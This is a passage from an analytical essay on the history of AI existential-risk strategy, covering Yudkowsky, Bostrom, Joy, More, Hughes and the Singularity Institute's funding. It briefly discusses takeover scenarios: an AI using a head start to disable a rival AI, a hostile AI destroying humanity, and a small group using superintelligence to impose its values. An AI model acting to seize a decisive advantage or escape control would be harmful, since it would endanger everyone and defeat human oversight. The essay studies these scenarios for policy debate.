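Yudkowsky then asks how many people have to cooperate for a plan to work. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A majority strategy needs most of some existing group, such as the members of a legislature or the countries in the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a particular task.

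He thinks unanimous strategies never work, although people keep proposing them. Majority strategies sometimes work, but they take decades, a lot of luck and many people's entire careers, and their odds look better than they are because history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. He thinks local strategies are usually the most plausible. Raising $100 million is hard, he says, but far easier than changing global politics.

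The facts about AI determine which kind of strategy we need, and we do not get to choose those facts. Yudkowsky describes four cases:

| What AIs turn out to be able to do | What could work |
|---|---|
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI, with help from human institutions, can hold off any number of hostile ones | An easy local strategy |
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, but it takes a majority of Friendly AIs to hold off a few hostile ones | A majority strategy |
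| The first AI past some threshold can destroy humanity if it is hostile, or protect it from all later AIs if it is Friendly | A very difficult local strategy |
| One hostile AI can destroy humanity in spite of the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Only a unanimous strategy, so in practice nothing |

Politics has a role in the second case. Yudkowsky suggests that a law might require researchers to disclose how they keep their AIs Friendly, or penalise them if their AIs cause damage. Such a law would be enough even though it would not prevent every accident.

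He bet on the third case, in which a lead of a few hours might be enough. In one of his examples, two AIs race to develop nanotechnology, and the first to succeed uses its six-hour lead to disable the other. Humans were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees in evolutionary terms, yet they ended up with all the technology. If AI is like this, someone could make a Friendly AI once, in one place, without having to persuade a parliament, but they would have to succeed on the first attempt and before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

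The same scheme explains his view of efforts to hold technology back. A group can speed up a useful technology locally, but slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and stopping it usually takes everyone. He therefore wanted people to ask which technologies they would rather see arrive first, and how much they could realistically influence the order. He did not think regulating supercomputers was promising, since laptops eventually match the power of earlier supercomputers. Nuclear inspectors can look for plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw materials for AI were already in people's wristwatches and dishwashers. He would not campaign for such rules, and expected AI researchers to fight them. He would not oppose them either, because he did not think the good side would need supercomputers.

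Part of this judgement about what would work now looks wrong, because the most capable AI systems need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than small machines. His other point, that as computers get cheaper people can build an AI with less understanding of how it works, still holds. Limits on hardware would therefore delay the problem without solving it. The institute, under its new name, later began campaigning for an international treaty.

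### Which premises favour a small team

The preference for a small team comes from the third premise, that one success is enough. If so, the team does not need the rest of the world to agree with it. The second premise, that machines do not acquire good goals by default, supports public research or inspecting everyone's machines as much as it supports a small team.

The local strategy needs only one careful team to succeed, but until then every careless team must fail, hold back or be slower. During that time, the strategy is just as vulnerable to a single defector as the unanimous strategies that Yudkowsky dismissed. He knew this, which is why he called the task extremely difficult. But his comparison between raising $100 million and changing world politics does not account for this vulnerability, because the money only allows a team to compete.

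Suppose, for illustration, that a careful team has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first, and that its design would then have a 50 per cent chance of working. Its chance of saving the world is 5 per cent. If a government could delay the other teams long enough to raise the chance of finishing first to 30 per cent, the chance of saving the world would rise to 15 per cent, and the extra time might also improve the design. So even someone who accepts all of Yudkowsky's premises has a reason to want some political help, unless they also think that politics can achieve almost nothing in the time available.

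A "local" project could also be large and public. Fermi's reactor was part of the Manhattan Project, which the American government ran and paid for. A national laboratory could try to build a Friendly AI without any international agreement, and $100 million is not much for a government. To prefer a handful of independent researchers, you have to think, as Yudkowsky did, that the difficulty lies mainly in ideas, which a few exceptional people might supply, rather than in equipment or organisation. You also have to trust those people to make a decision on everyone's behalf, and James Hughes calls this special role for one group messianic.

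If takeoff is slow, the case for a small team becomes much weaker. An AI that stayed near the human level for years could do damage without destroying everyone, so researchers could learn from one another's accidents and legislators could respond to actual harms. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that it should then be possible to switch to a majority strategy. He thought it safer to prepare for a fast takeoff because those preparations would also work for a slow one, just as a bridge that can carry trucks can also carry cars. That seems right for designing a machine but wrong for political preparation, since on his own account a majority strategy takes decades. People who wait to see whether takeoff is slow before they start building a movement may well find that even a slow takeoff leaves them too little time.

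The number of serious competitors also matters, as the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in 2008, which the institute published as a book in 2013. They disagreed above all about whether a single project could leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to consist of many small improvements that groups would sell to or copy from one another, so that all would advance more or less together. If he is right, a Friendly AI will have to exist alongside other AIs that it cannot overpower, and a perfect design will do little good unless someone persuades or compels most other developers to adopt it. The leading AI companies have stayed fairly close to one another so far, as Hanson would have predicted. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose claim is about what happens after a threshold that perhaps nobody has crossed yet.

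The institute also considered other strategies. In 2009 its researcher Carl Shulman presented "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" at a European conference on computing and philosophy. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a later series of posts on strategy, lists forming a Friendly AI team as one option alongside raising awareness of the dangers, changing the order in which technologies arrive and looking for ways to confine an AI. It compares them in advance because nobody can try out several intelligence explosions to see which strategy works best.

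### Peter Thiel and the institute's finances

The Singularity Institute hoped to shape the future of humanity, but for most of this period it had less money than many local charities. *SIAI* (2011), an examination of its tax filings by a reader of its website Less Wrong who was wondering whether to donate, puts its funds at about $32,000 at the end of 2004. The institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants between 2002 and 2005, and through a salary from 2006.

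The institute's income began to rise in 2006, when large donors arrived. The best known was Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, who gave $125,000 in 2007. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 that year and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. These three gifts totaled $323,000, most of what the institute received from the public that year. Yudkowsky's example of what a local strategy might raise was $100 million, about 300 times as much. In 2009 the institute reported a theft of $118,803, for which it was seeking restitution in court, and its reserves would not have covered a year's spending. The reviewer had expected to find many small donors and was surprised by how much depended on a few rich ones, but he still decided to donate.

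American tax law gave the institute a reason to want small gifts. To count as a public charity, an organisation must get at least a tenth of its support from the public, and preferably a third. Anything one person gives beyond 2 per cent of the total over four years doesn't count towards that share. A charity with only two donors could therefore count at most 4 per cent of its support as public. Each small donation allowed the institute to accept more from large donors like Thiel.

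Thiel explained his reasons in a statement the institute used in a 2011 appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*. He wanted serious research on how to make AI friendly to humans, and thought the institute had done very well on a "shoestring budget". He asked, as an investor would, where a small amount of money could make a big difference, and called his gifts a very leveraged kind of philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, said in another appeal, the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, that he had found nobody in his part of the world who took the problem as seriously, so it was worth following the institute across ten time zones.

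Some people who took the problem seriously did not want to fund the institute's work on it. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities, accepted that dangerous AI was worth worrying about but did not find the institute a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky later set out his objections, and the institute's executive director defended the institute in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. The claim of 2002 had left out the possibility that someone could believe superintelligence matters more than anything else and still doubt that this particular group would make any difference to it. But Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, had given the institute almost $15 million by June 2022.

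The institute spent its money mostly on talking to people. With Thiel and Kurzweil, it launched the annual Singularity Summit in 2006, and by 2010 the conference was making a surplus. It founded Less Wrong in 2009, after Yudkowsky finished a long series of essays on how to reason well, and brought in students as visiting fellows to write papers. The reviewer's list of its achievements from 2005 to 2009 contains essays, papers, talks and conferences, but no software. This makes sense if you think nobody yet knows how to build a Friendly AI. But it also means the institute spent much of its effort on changing people's minds, which is the first step in a majority strategy.

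In late 2012 Singularity University, a Californian school for entrepreneurs that Kurzweil had co-founded, took over the Summit. *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012) asked for money for research and offered to match donations up to $115,000. Yudkowsky by then thought the word "Singularity" had picked up too many unwelcome associations to be useful. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concentrated on the mathematics of specifying a machine's goals and keeping them stable.

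## The case for treating superintelligence as a matter of public policy

Yudkowsky hoped that a few programmers could make superintelligence safe without having to persuade legislators. Others who took the same forecasts seriously thought governments would have to deal with the danger. Transhumanists began to argue about this in earnest in 2000, after an outsider proposed stopping some of the research.

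### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made his case as an outsider in the *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He accepted much of what Kurzweil and Moravec predicted. He thought that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for intelligent robots. But he had spent his career struggling to make software reliable, and in his experience people overestimate their ability to design things. He did not expect them to do better when designing a possible successor to the human species.

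Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, so that a single accident or attack could keep spreading. Nuclear weapons require rare materials, and governments had developed them in their own laboratories. Companies, however, were developing the new technologies for profit, and anyone could copy the knowledge. Joy considered defences such as the nanotechnological immune system that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, but feared that such a system might attack the biosphere itself. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

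Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons unilaterally, because they would take great effort to create but be easy for others to copy. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy wanted a similar system for dangerous civilian research, with checks on laboratories and in cyberspace, new protection for companies' intellectual property, and a code of ethics that would oblige scientists to blow the whistle. He admitted that the system would have to be larger than any before it and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

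The biological weapons treaty is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. Governments were also giving up weapons they had little use for, whereas people expected the technologies Joy wanted to restrict to cure cancer.

The Extropians replied within weeks. Max More, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that promised health, wealth and military power, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible people held back, he argued, the least responsible people would end up with the most dangerous technologies. He therefore wanted open societies to move faster and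 develop defences as they went. He thought people should absorb artificial intelligence into their bodies and organisations, so that humans and machines would never become opponents.

Joy had treated relinquishing the technologies as a reasonable sacrifice to avoid extinction. More objected on ethical grounds that Joy had left out everyone who would die without them. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that we overlook because it happens one person at a time. He even held that relinquishment might be wrong if it did improve humanity's chances of survival, because he valued knowledge and growth above safety.

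More's practical objection is strong against a ban that has to be perfect. It is a much weaker argument that speed is safe, since developing technology faster helps only if defences improve faster than the means of attack. He gave no particular reason to expect that defences would do so with a runaway superintelligence, and granted that people needed to think more about it. He also accepted what Kurzweil called "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which developers give up some dangerous designs, as long as they did so voluntarily. An example is building nanomachines that stop working without some rare ingredient.

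### Existential risk as a subject of research

Nick Bostrom wanted to compare such dangers systematically. In *Existential Risks*, a paper he wrote in 2001 and published in 2002, he thanked Joy and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for their help. People who favoured public policy and people who favoured a small team were still discussing these dangers with each other.

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of your car is personal and endurable. Genocide is local and terminal, because it destroys a whole people, while a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and a disaster can be terminal even if people survive it, provided that it permanently cripples what they could become. Bostrom gives the kinds of existential disaster rather theatrical names:

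- In a bang, a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life.
- In a crunch, people survive but never manage to become posthuman.
- In a shriek, a posthuman world arrives but contains only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things we value.

Superintelligence could cause a bang if its makers gave it a badly chosen goal. In Bostrom's example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He tentatively ranked this as the fourth most likely bang, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in.

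Superintelligence could also cause a shriek without malfunctioning. A small group that controlled the first one might use it to impose its own values on the world forever. This is a serious problem with leaving its development to one careful team, because the team might solve every technical problem and still produce an existential disaster. Outsiders therefore have a reason to want some say over the team's aims.

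The idea of a crunch makes Bostrom's definition more controversial than it may look. He would count it as a disaster if humanity lived contentedly for a million years without ever enhancing itself, or if it adopted Joy's relinquishment permanently. Critics who call the study of existential risk rebranded transhumanism can point to this part of the definition. But someone who doesn't want to become posthuman can still worry about extinction, and most of Bostrom's practical advice would still apply.

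Bostrom's case for politics rests mainly on two features of existential risks. We cannot manage them by trial and error, because we may have no chance to learn from the first error. And reducing them is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they help to pay. A safety measure that costs $10 billion and is worth $1 billion to each of a hundred countries would bring them a combined net gain of $90 billion, yet no country would buy it for its own benefit alone. Countries therefore need a way to share the cost, and Bostrom called for an international framework to do this. He also wanted more research, complaining that there was more scholarly work at the time on the dung fly than on existential risks. His other proposals included more public debate and a watchdog for hazardous physics experiments.

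He put the chance of an existential disaster at 25 per cent or more. He acknowledged that this estimate was subjective and added that even 1 per cent would justify serious attention.

Bostrom allowed for the possibility that some countries would not cooperate. He imagined a future in which one laboratory has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, rivals will soon follow, and anyone who has one can make self-replicating machines that destroy the biosphere. He argued that if a country refused to regulate its assemblers, the others should try persuasion, then pressure and finally force. He regarded the decision to go ahead without regulation as itself an act of aggression, but said that any attack should do no more than necessary and that compensation might be appropriate.

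The conclusion is plausible in his example because he stipulates that everyone can predict the danger. Real governments would have to act on disputed forecasts, and a mistaken attack on a country with nuclear weapons could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Preventive force would need much better evidence than a research programme does, since the research would do little harm if the danger proved imaginary.

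### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom accepted Joy's point that a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines might be fatal, and More's point that no ban is likely to prevent every breach. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from the dangerous ones. For example, governments could pay for vaccines and sensors while delaying work on biological weapons. Even a delay that everyone knows is temporary may then be enough, provided that the defence is ready when it ends.

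Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once we had it, it could help us with nanotechnology and much else. Getting nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had also preferred that superintelligence come first, for similar reasons.

As a hypothetical example, suppose superintelligence carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk unless a safe superintelligence already exists to manage it. People have a 70 per cent chance of surviving both if superintelligence comes first, but a 56 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.7) if nanotechnology comes first, because they must then survive each risk in turn.

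But if the rush to be first raises the risk from superintelligence to 45 per cent, our chance of survival is 55 per cent, and the better order gains us nothing. Bostrom's 2001 advice therefore depends on how much safer superintelligence would become if people had longer to prepare for it. His paper hardly discusses this question, which is now the main disagreement in debates about slowing AI down.

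### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes a moral argument for putting safety ahead of speed, although it begins as an argument for speed. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives, so every year we delay colonising space reduces the number of those lives.

To estimate the loss, he assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from the resources of each star. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts roughly a century, we lose about 10³⁸ lives for every century of delay.

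Bostrom converts this to 10²⁹ lives per second. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the figure should be closer to 3 × 10²⁸, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. He also makes an estimate for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, assuming ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss is then about 30 trillion lives per second, which he gives as more than ten trillion.

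Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should compare the loss from delaying a flourishing civilisation with the loss from never reaching one, even though they might conclude that nothing matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could flourish for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of that time. Raising the chance that civilisation flourishes at all by one percentage point is worth at least as much. This reasoning leads to his best-known figure, that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

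The enormous number of lives cancels out of this last comparison because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction. The result depends on how long the future could be. Even if civilisation could last only 10,000 years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a century of delay, which is far longer than any pause that people now propose. You can therefore accept that safety should come first without believing in simulated minds or the colonisation of galaxies.

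The argument depends on giving distant lives nearly the same weight as present ones. If you discounted the value of future lives by 1 per cent a year, even an endless future would be worth only about as much as the next hundred years at full value. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify about one year of delay, rather than ten million. Bostrom says his view can hold under some discounting, but this much would remove most of its force. The argument also doesn't establish which policies reduce the risk. A treaty might make everyone safer, or it might leave development to whoever ignores it.

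Bostrom also considered people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction is bad because it would shorten six billion lives by perhaps 40 years each. That would be terrible, but of the same order as poverty and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else. They also have a reason to hurry if people now alive might be able to stop ageing and enjoy the benefits to come, because anyone who dies of old age first will miss them.

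Bostrom and More thus disagree about delay for reasons beyond their forecasts. More counted the people who would die while they waited for new medicine. On Bostrom's standard utilitarian view, those deaths are real losses but tiny compared with all the lives that might follow. Later writers have mostly kept that conclusion and forgotten how he reached it. The wiki entry *astronomical waste* notes that they usually apply the phrase to the loss from extinction, whereas Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

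### Hughes's democratic transhumanism

James Hughes wanted government involvement for reasons that did not depend on colonising other stars. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) contrasted the World Transhumanist Association with the Extropians, who he said usually dismissed catastrophes as unlikely or trusted the market to prevent them. The association's founding declaration warned that advanced technology might cause extinction and called for a social order in which people could carry out responsible decisions. Its official FAQ, which Bostrom helped write, suggested taxes and free public services for societies that found the inequalities caused by such technology unacceptable. Anders Sandberg (2002), a Swedish transhumanist who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, called an early version of Hughes's essay important but disagreed with its conclusions.

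In a second essay, *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) tried to persuade libertarian transhumanists that they needed the state. A libertarian might require a nanotechnology company to insure itself against the damage it could do, which would give it a financial reason to be careful. Hughes asked what insurance policy would cover the destruction of the biosphere. No company could pay for that damage, and nobody would be left to make a claim. Only governments could prevent such accidents, and Hughes reported that thinking about them had moved even Max More away from strict libertarianism.

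Hughes also argued that if people had to choose between unregulated technologies and a ban, many would choose the ban. Credible safety rules would give them another option, so regulation could protect the transhumanist project from its opponents. He also thought people would resist enhancements that only the rich could buy. He wanted national health insurance to cover enhancements, and a guaranteed income and shorter working week for people who lost their jobs to automation.

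Hughes developed this programme in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Utne Reader's *Humanity* reported that he hoped to convince fellow liberals that a democratic, pro-technology transhumanism was the way of the "Next Left". The libertarian magazine Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway* found the book "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded" and predicted that libertarians would win the future. Hughes and his allies soon replaced "democratic transhumanism" with "technoprogressive", which he called more elegant in an interview with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In *Technoprogressive Biopolitics of Human Enhancement*, Hughes (2009) looked for ways to build a majority for technoprogressive policies in ageing societies that needed affordable health care.

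Bostrom and Hughes both wanted public action, but they would have spent public money very differently. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, was to maximise the probability of an outcome without an existential disaster. This rule gives no special priority to insurance for enhancements unless it makes such a disaster less likely, and Bostrom warned against spending effort on "feel-good projects" while larger dangers remained. Hughes treated equal access to enhancements as one of the main aims of policy.

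Hughes and Bostrom also valued democracy for different reasons. Hughes thought people are generally happier when they control the natural and social forces that shape their lives, so democratic control was part of the future he wanted. Bostrom considered democratic traditions worth cultivating, but his argument for public debate was largely practical. He thought that without some public support, democracies would find it hard to act decisively before a disaster showed what was at stake.

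Much of Hughes's programme would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never came. Its weakness is that it relies on a familiar kind of safety regulation, in which a company proves that its product is safe before people use it. That suits a drug or a brain implant, which can harm its first few users without harming everyone else. If Bostrom is right that some technologies allow no second attempt, regulators would need to judge them before the decisive trial, and Hughes did not explain how they could do so.

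### The member surveys and the 2009 board contest

Hughes surveyed the World Transhumanist Association's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007. By 2007 it had about 5,000 members. Over the three surveys, left-wing transhumanists outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one, and 16 per cent of respondents called themselves technoprogressive in 2007. Only a minority expected a Singularity by 2050. More than nine in ten expected progress to come from human effort rather than divine intervention.

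Hughes also reports a poll of the Extropians' email list in early 2002, with very different results. Of those who answered, 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15 per cent chose other views that mostly favoured a minimal state. On average they expected the next upheaval that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017, while 21 per cent expected no single event of that kind. The question was looser than whether there will be a Singularity, so we cannot compare the answers directly.

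Neither group was a random sample of transhumanists. Some people had joined the association because they disliked the Extropians' politics, and Hughes, who ran its surveys, was also a leading member of its left. The results are still good evidence that not all transhumanists were libertarians waiting for the Singularity, but they are weaker evidence about who had the money or energy to run things.

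In 2009, according to Hughes, libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned to take over the association's board and pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, who promoted self-governing settlements at sea. He says they went on to dominate the transhumanist movement with the help of Peter Thiel's donations.

Hughes belonged to the side that lost, and the winners' account is harder to find. His opponents could describe the takeover he alleges as an election. If two-thirds of the members really were on the left, we need to know why they didn't keep their majority on the board. Perhaps few of them voted, or they cared about things other than the candidates' economic views. Hughes's account is credible evidence of a bitter split, but it does not establish that the members had come to prefer the Singularitarians' view of the future, or that Thiel's money decided the vote.

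### From the Future of Humanity Institute to the present

By then, Bostrom had built an academic base outside the association. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, partly to study existential risks (Bloom, Pace and colleagues, *Existential risk*). Its researchers could work on pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence without joining a transhumanist organisation. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), Bostrom replaced his earlier risk categories, which included "bangs" and "whimpers", with four plainer ones: extinction, permanent stagnation, a flawed form of technological maturity, and ruin after a good start.

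His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much larger audience. Near the beginning, he explains that he avoids the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". But he kept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and still thought that one machine might gain a decisive lead over everyone else, so a sudden and total break remained possible in his view.

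The book also improved on Bostrom's earlier treatment of timing. He distinguished a "state risk", which builds up for as long as we remain in some condition, from a "step risk", which comes with a particular transition. The risk of an asteroid strike grows with every century we cannot deflect one. The risk from creating superintelligence depends much more on how well prepared we are when we take the step. Extra time is therefore useful if people spend it learning to control such a machine. Bostrom wanted more research on control and more international collaboration, and argued that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity.

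Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. In a closing statement, the institute described growing administrative difficulties with the philosophy faculty, which had frozen its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. By then other research groups had taken up its subject, and the British and American governments had set up institutes to test AI systems.

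Hughes has remained at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which has worked with the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston on the effects of AI on work and public life. He was writing about these problems in 2002, and they exist whether or not a superintelligence arrives.

Bostrom now works through his own small organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. In a 2025 paper he explored a model in which companies develop advanced AI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. Wide ownership would spread the gains and give more countries a reason to want the project to go well. People with no money to invest would need another way to share in the gains.

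In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returns to people who care only about those already alive. He assumes those now living have about 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence which cured ageing might raise this to 1,400. On those figures, building it increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). Waiting can still be better if safety research is reducing the risk quickly, so under many assumptions he favours moving fast until the technology is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully.

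The conclusion of Bostrom's new calculation is much closer to More's reply to Joy than to the advice usually drawn from "Astronomical Waste". The calculation deliberately leaves out future generations, whose lives supplied nearly all the value in his earlier argument, so it does not refute that argument. A government that used his work to decide how long to delay superintelligence would first have to decide how much weight to give those generations.

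## James Hughes's account of millennialist bias among transhumanists

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to reduce the danger from superintelligence, while James Hughes asked why so many of their fellow transhumanists did not treat it as a political problem at all. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which also contains Yudkowsky's case for a small team, Hughes suggested that expecting the end of the world distorts people's judgement in predictable ways. He returned to the subject in 2012 in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. By then his side had lost the contest for the World Transhumanist Association's board, and he was much harsher about the winners.

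Hughes asks how people who expect paradise or catastrophe misjudge the risks, and what they then fail to do. He says in the chapter that he is not assessing the evidence for rapid change, and he distinguishes fear of a nuclear war, which could happen, from fear of a prophesied supernatural event.

### Four biases and their effect on politics

Two of the biases Hughes describes are about how things will turn out. Utopian optimism, which he calls the manic error, is the tendency to assume that history is heading somewhere wonderful. Apocalyptic pessimism, the depressive error, is the tendency to assume that it is heading for a cataclysm. The other two biases are about whether people can affect the outcome. Fatalists think nothing anyone does will change it, while messianists think it depends on one particular person, group or project.

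The biases can combine. For example, someone who is sure that machines will kill us whatever we do is both a pessimist and a fatalist. Expecting ruin unless one's own team succeeds combines pessimism about everyone else with a messianic view of oneself.

Hughes claims that all four biases lead people to underestimate what they could achieve through politics. This is easy to see for fatalists, and an optimist who thinks progress is automatic has little reason to campaign. Messianists are a harder case because they are trying to save everybody. Hughes replies that they want the public to approve of their mission, which is different from winning popular support for a policy.

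Hughes's claim is least convincing for pessimists, because people who are terrified of a technology often want governments to ban it. Hughes himself notes that environmentalists used Bill Joy's essay to argue for bans, and that in 2003 the lobby group ETC called for a government moratorium on nanotechnology. These people may have wanted bad policies, but they were not neglecting politics. Hughes could plausibly argue that pessimists undervalue milder measures such as safety rules, but that is a narrower claim than the one he makes.

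Hughes also thinks that people who find politics too slow may come to favour authoritarian leaders or violence, because these promise quick results. Believers tend to divide the world into friends and enemies of the coming order. They may treat people with slightly different beliefs as worse than open opponents, and so drive away possible allies.

Hughes concedes that a sensible person might have any of the four attitudes, because the facts sometimes justify them. People were right to be terrified during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and had good reason for hope when the Cold War ended. He cites Gandhi, Einstein and Hitler as individuals who had a unique effect on history. If two colliding neutron stars sent a burst of gamma rays towards us, we would be helpless. As a remedy, he proposes a kind of "historically informed cognitive therapy", in which people who notice one of these reactions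 in themselves check whether they are ignoring evidence or other explanations.

Hughes does not want to get rid of millennial hopes, which he credits with helping to inspire medieval peasant revolts and the American civil rights movement, though he thinks such movements did best when they pursued earthly goals by human means. In the 2012 article, he hopes for a left-wing millennialist transhumanism that would promise everyone a basic income and anti-ageing treatments under a world government. He therefore does not consider himself free of the millennialism he sees in other transhumanists.

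Some religious transhumanists welcomed his analysis. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, Lincoln Cannon (2008) translated the four biases into Mormon terms and advised fellow believers tempted by fatalism to read dark prophecies as warnings they could still act on. Later that year, in *Messianic Postures toward Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon (2008) complained that people hoping for a friendly AI were looking for a Messiah outside themselves. He wanted them to enhance their own minds and share the responsibility for saving one another. Hughes would have liked the shared responsibility, but neither self-enhancement nor building a friendly AI is a public policy.

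### The four tests applied

The table applies Hughes's definitions to four people and one organisation. An H marks a verdict that Hughes himself gave in 2008 or 2012. The unmarked verdicts are based on what the people concerned wrote.

| | Utopian | Apocalyptic | Fatalist | Messianic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes (H) | No (H) | About the pace of change (H) | No |
| Moravec | For those who become machines (H) | For those left behind (H) | Mostly | No |
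| Joy | No (H) | Yes (H) | No | No |
| Singularity Institute | In its early years | Unless Friendly AI comes first | No | Yes (H) |
| Bostrom | No | No | No | No |

Kurzweil is only partly fatalistic. He thinks wars and depressions barely affect the growth of computing, but he supports regulatory oversight and some prohibitions, so he thinks people can influence how safely they use it.

The case against Moravec is stronger. In his 2002 essay on transhumanist politics, Hughes quotes Moravec's answer to a critic who had asked what robots would do to society. Moravec said that it "doesn't matter what people do", because they would fall away like the second stage of a rocket. He later suggested taxing robot companies to pay everyone a pension, but he did not think this would stop robots from eventually replacing people.

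Hughes says that Joy, like Kurzweil, distrusted regulatory solutions. This is hard to reconcile with Joy's article in *Wired*, in which he called for an inspection system modelled on the biological and chemical weapons treaties. Joy was pessimistic, but he wanted more collective action than almost anyone else in the debate.

Bostrom is the hardest to classify. He put the chance of an existential disaster at 25 per cent or more, and you could call that apocalyptic. The table doesn't classify him that way because he gave a probability and proposed ways of lowering it. We would need to know the true risk to say whether his estimate was biased toward pessimism or optimism. Hughes says Bostrom's work on catastrophes helped push transhumanists to take regulation and security policy seriously.

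### The Year 2000 bug, bioterrorism and the influenza genome

Hughes thinks that fear of an apocalypse can do good if it moves institutions to act, and his best example is the Year 2000 bug. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, and in the late 1990s some writers warned that at midnight on 31 December 1999, the computers running power plants, air traffic control and sewers would read the year 2000 as 1900 and stop working. Some Christians saw this as a sign of the end times, while secular pessimists stocked up on food, guns and generators. A few opponents of technology wanted everyone to return to a nineteenth-century way of life.

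Meanwhile hundreds of thousands of software engineers learned obsolete programming languages and rewrote the old code. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, often replacing whole systems because that was cheaper than repairing them. Very little went wrong on the day. Hughes reports that many analysts credit the preparations for this, and that the new equipment probably raised productivity somewhat, but he admits the spending may have been excessive.

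It is hard to know how much the fear of an apocalypse contributed. A company would have repaired its payroll system to avoid ordinary losses and lawsuits, even if nobody had predicted the collapse of society. Some countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. The danger may have been exaggerated, or these countries may have benefited from repairs that software suppliers made for everyone.

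The Y2K bug was also unusually easy to deal with. Everyone knew the date and the cause, engineers could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward, and each organisation could fix its own machines without waiting for the others. None of this is true of superintelligence. The case shows that people can respond sensibly to a frightening prediction when they know exactly what to fix, but not how they would respond to a vaguer one.

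Hughes's example of misdirected fear is American spending on bioterrorism. In the 1990s, after details of the former Soviet Union's biological weapons research came to light, people worried that terrorists would engineer new diseases. The Clinton administration and Congress funded large preparedness programmes. The journalist Laurie Garrett and other public health advocates argued that the money would do far more good if governments used it to detect and fight new infectious diseases worldwide. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration put still more emphasis on terrorism. Hughes attributes this partly to the millennial expectations of the religious right and of secular neo-conservatives, and partly to lobbying by biotechnology companies.

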